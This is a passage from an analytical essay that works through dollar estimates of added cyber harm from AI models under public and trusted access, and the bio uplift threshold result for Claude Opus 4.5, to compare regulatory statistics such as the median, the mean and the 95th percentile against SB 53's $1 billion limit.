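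To bring the total under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the level under public access. This target depends on the baseline, as the total does, and is 7.4% at the bottom of the interval and 0.7% at the top. A regulator who tested an upper percentile would therefore demand far better safeguards than one who tested the median.

Anterola and colleagues call all of this illustrative. They chose the division among the ten attacks to add up to $500 billion, and the exposure factors are their own guesses, without sources or ranges. The results are single figures, not distributions, so the paper gives no mean, median or percentile of the added harm.

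### Public access

The baseline's interval allows rough estimates of the missing statistics. A lognormal curve with its 5th percentile at $100 billion and its 95th at $1 trillion has a median of $316 billion and a mean of $404 billion. Neither is $500 billion, so the curve is only an approximation. The added harm from public access is proportional to the baseline, so its 5th percentile is $13.6 billion, its median about $43 billion, its mean $55 billion and its 95th percentile $136 billion. This supports Anterola and colleagues' claim that the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole interval.

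Changing other uncertain inputs does not bring the estimate under the limit. Raising the success rate in the network attack from 26% to 88%, the two ends of its confidence interval, raises the total only from $58 billion to $76 billion. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, but Anterola and colleagues show that $18 billion would remain even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the least skilled attackers. The overall error factor would have to be about 125 for the 10th percentile to fall below $1 billion.

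The verdict is robust partly because the limit is so low, at only $1 billion, or 0.2% of the baseline. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, simple malware, invoice fraud and similar crimes, and a model that never completed the network attack would still add about $50 billion. A $1 billion limit on this total would therefore rule out public access to models far weaker than those the cyber-range trigger was designed to catch.

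### Trusted access

Trusted access adds $0.06 billion at the bottom of the baseline interval, $0.32 billion in the middle and $0.63 billion at the top. All three are below the limit, so uncertainty about the baseline alone cannot change the verdict. Anterola and colleagues still call this result sensitive to calibration, because the top value is within a factor of two of the limit and no evidence supports the exposure factors.

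Suppose the published exposure factors are medians, and the true factors could all be higher or lower by the same multiple. The 95th percentile of the added harm then reaches $1 billion when that multiple has an error factor of about 3, and the mean reaches $1 billion at an error factor of about 15. The median stays at $0.2 billion however wide the uncertainty is.

An error factor of 3 is modest for quantities that nobody has measured. Each exposure factor is mainly a product of four guesses about how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often the company fails to notice. If the four are independent and each has an error factor of only 2, the product has an error factor of 4. Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies also differ by a factor of seven, with 60% from the simulated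 network and 8.4% from multiplying the steps.

The company can measure part of the exposure factor. If testers posing as criminals made 200 applications for access and the company refused them all, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate. The company would also need figures for stolen accounts, insiders, customers who resell access and users who get past the model's refusals.

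The choice of what harm to count can change the verdict, just as the choice of statistic can. The $12 billion for ransomware counts only the harm from extra attempts and assumes that the 50,000 existing attempts still succeed half the time. If those attackers also used AI and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion. Making the same change for all attacks by low- and medium-skilled criminals raises the figure for trusted access from $0.32 billion to $0.82 billion, or to $1.6 billion at the top of the baseline interval. The median and the mean would then meet the limit, but the 95th percentile would not, even if the exposure factors were exactly right.

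A model kept inside the company adds less than $0.01 billion by every baseline statistic, provided nobody steals it. If criminals stole the weights and shared them freely, the result would resemble publishing them, which adds $136 billion a year. A 1% yearly chance of such a theft would raise the mean by about $1.4 billion, enough to exceed the limit, but would not change the median or the 95th percentile.

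### A yearly total and a single disaster

SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total from millions of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the threshold only as an order of magnitude. A total above $1 billion doesn't show that any single attack would be a catastrophe.

Their inputs also allow a rough estimate of the chance of a single disaster, which they do not calculate. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion per success on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and a national-scale compromise. They assume 60 and 12 attempts a year without AI. AI adds 2% to both, and the added attempts succeed 0.2% and 0.1% of the time:

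60 × 0.02 × 0.002 + 12 × 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0026.

Public access would thus cause such an incident about once in 380 years, or 26 times as often as a limit of one in 10,000 per year allows. With the exposure factor of 0.09 for states, trusted access would cause one about every 4,200 years, still 2.4 times as often as the limit allows. With the same inputs, trusted access meets the limit on yearly harm but exceeds the limit on disasters.

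These two attacks contribute about $0.01 billion of the $67.9 billion total. Anterola and colleagues kept the attacks' success rates small but above zero for transparency, and note that setting the rates for the most sophisticated attacks to zero would barely change the total. But whether the estimate meets a limit on single disasters depends almost entirely on those rates. An analyst who builds a model to test one kind of limit has little reason to refine the numbers that matter for the other.

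### A result just under the line

There is no comparable estimate for biology, because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to fill in the numbers. They do specify a statistic for a future threshold, the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success. Safeguards would be required if it exceeded a set multiple, such as two, and the increase was concentrated in the steps that now hold attackers back.

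Suppose the estimated multiple is lognormal, with a median of 1.2 and an error factor of 3. The mean is 1.5 and the 90th percentile is 2.8, so a rule based on the 90th percentile would require safeguards that a rule based on the mean would not. SaferAI's example claim uses 90% in the opposite direction, raising an alarm only when harm is almost certain to be high.

Anthropic tested how much its models helped people write protocols for a biological attack, and had set a threshold of twice the score of people without the model. People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported this figure from a small sample without a confidence interval. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of almost any interval would be above it.

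### The verdicts side by side

The first three columns of the table use the limit of $1 billion a year and the lognormal approximation of the baseline. The third also assumes an error factor of 10 for the exposure factors. The last column applies to SaferAI's human panel, with a limit set anywhere between the 75th percentile and the mean.

| Convention | Public access | Trusted access, exposure known | Trusted access, exposure uncertain | Ransomware attack, human panel |
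|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fails, $43 billion | Passes, $0.2 billion | Passes, $0.2 billion | Passes |
| Mean | Fails, $55 billion | Passes, $0.26 billion | Passes, $0.7 billion | Fails |
| Best estimate | Fails, $68 billion | Passes, $0.32 billion | Passes, $0.32 billion | Not published |
| 95th percentile | Fails, $136 billion | Passes, $0.63 billion | Fails, $2.6 billion | Not published |
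| 95/95 criterion, on simulated outcomes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Not published |
| Prescribed model, if the regulator adopts this calculation | Fails | Passes | Passes | No model prescribed |
| Safety case | Fails unless the developer can refute the inputs | Depends on evidence about exposure | Depends on evidence about exposure | Depends on the argument |

If the median of a lognormal estimate is above the limit, the mean and the 95th percentile are too, so the developer fails under all three statistics. If the median is below the limit, the developer fails on the 95th percentile once the error factor exceeds the ratio of the limit to the median. For trusted access that ratio is 5, so the developer fails on the 95th percentile at an overall error factor above 5, and on the mean at about 19.

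The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI can be converted to constant yearly rates. The median expert's forecast is then about four times a limit of one in 10,000 a year, so it fails whichever of the three statistics a regulator tests. The median superforecaster's forecast is half the limit, so its 95th percentile would fail if the error factor were just over 2.
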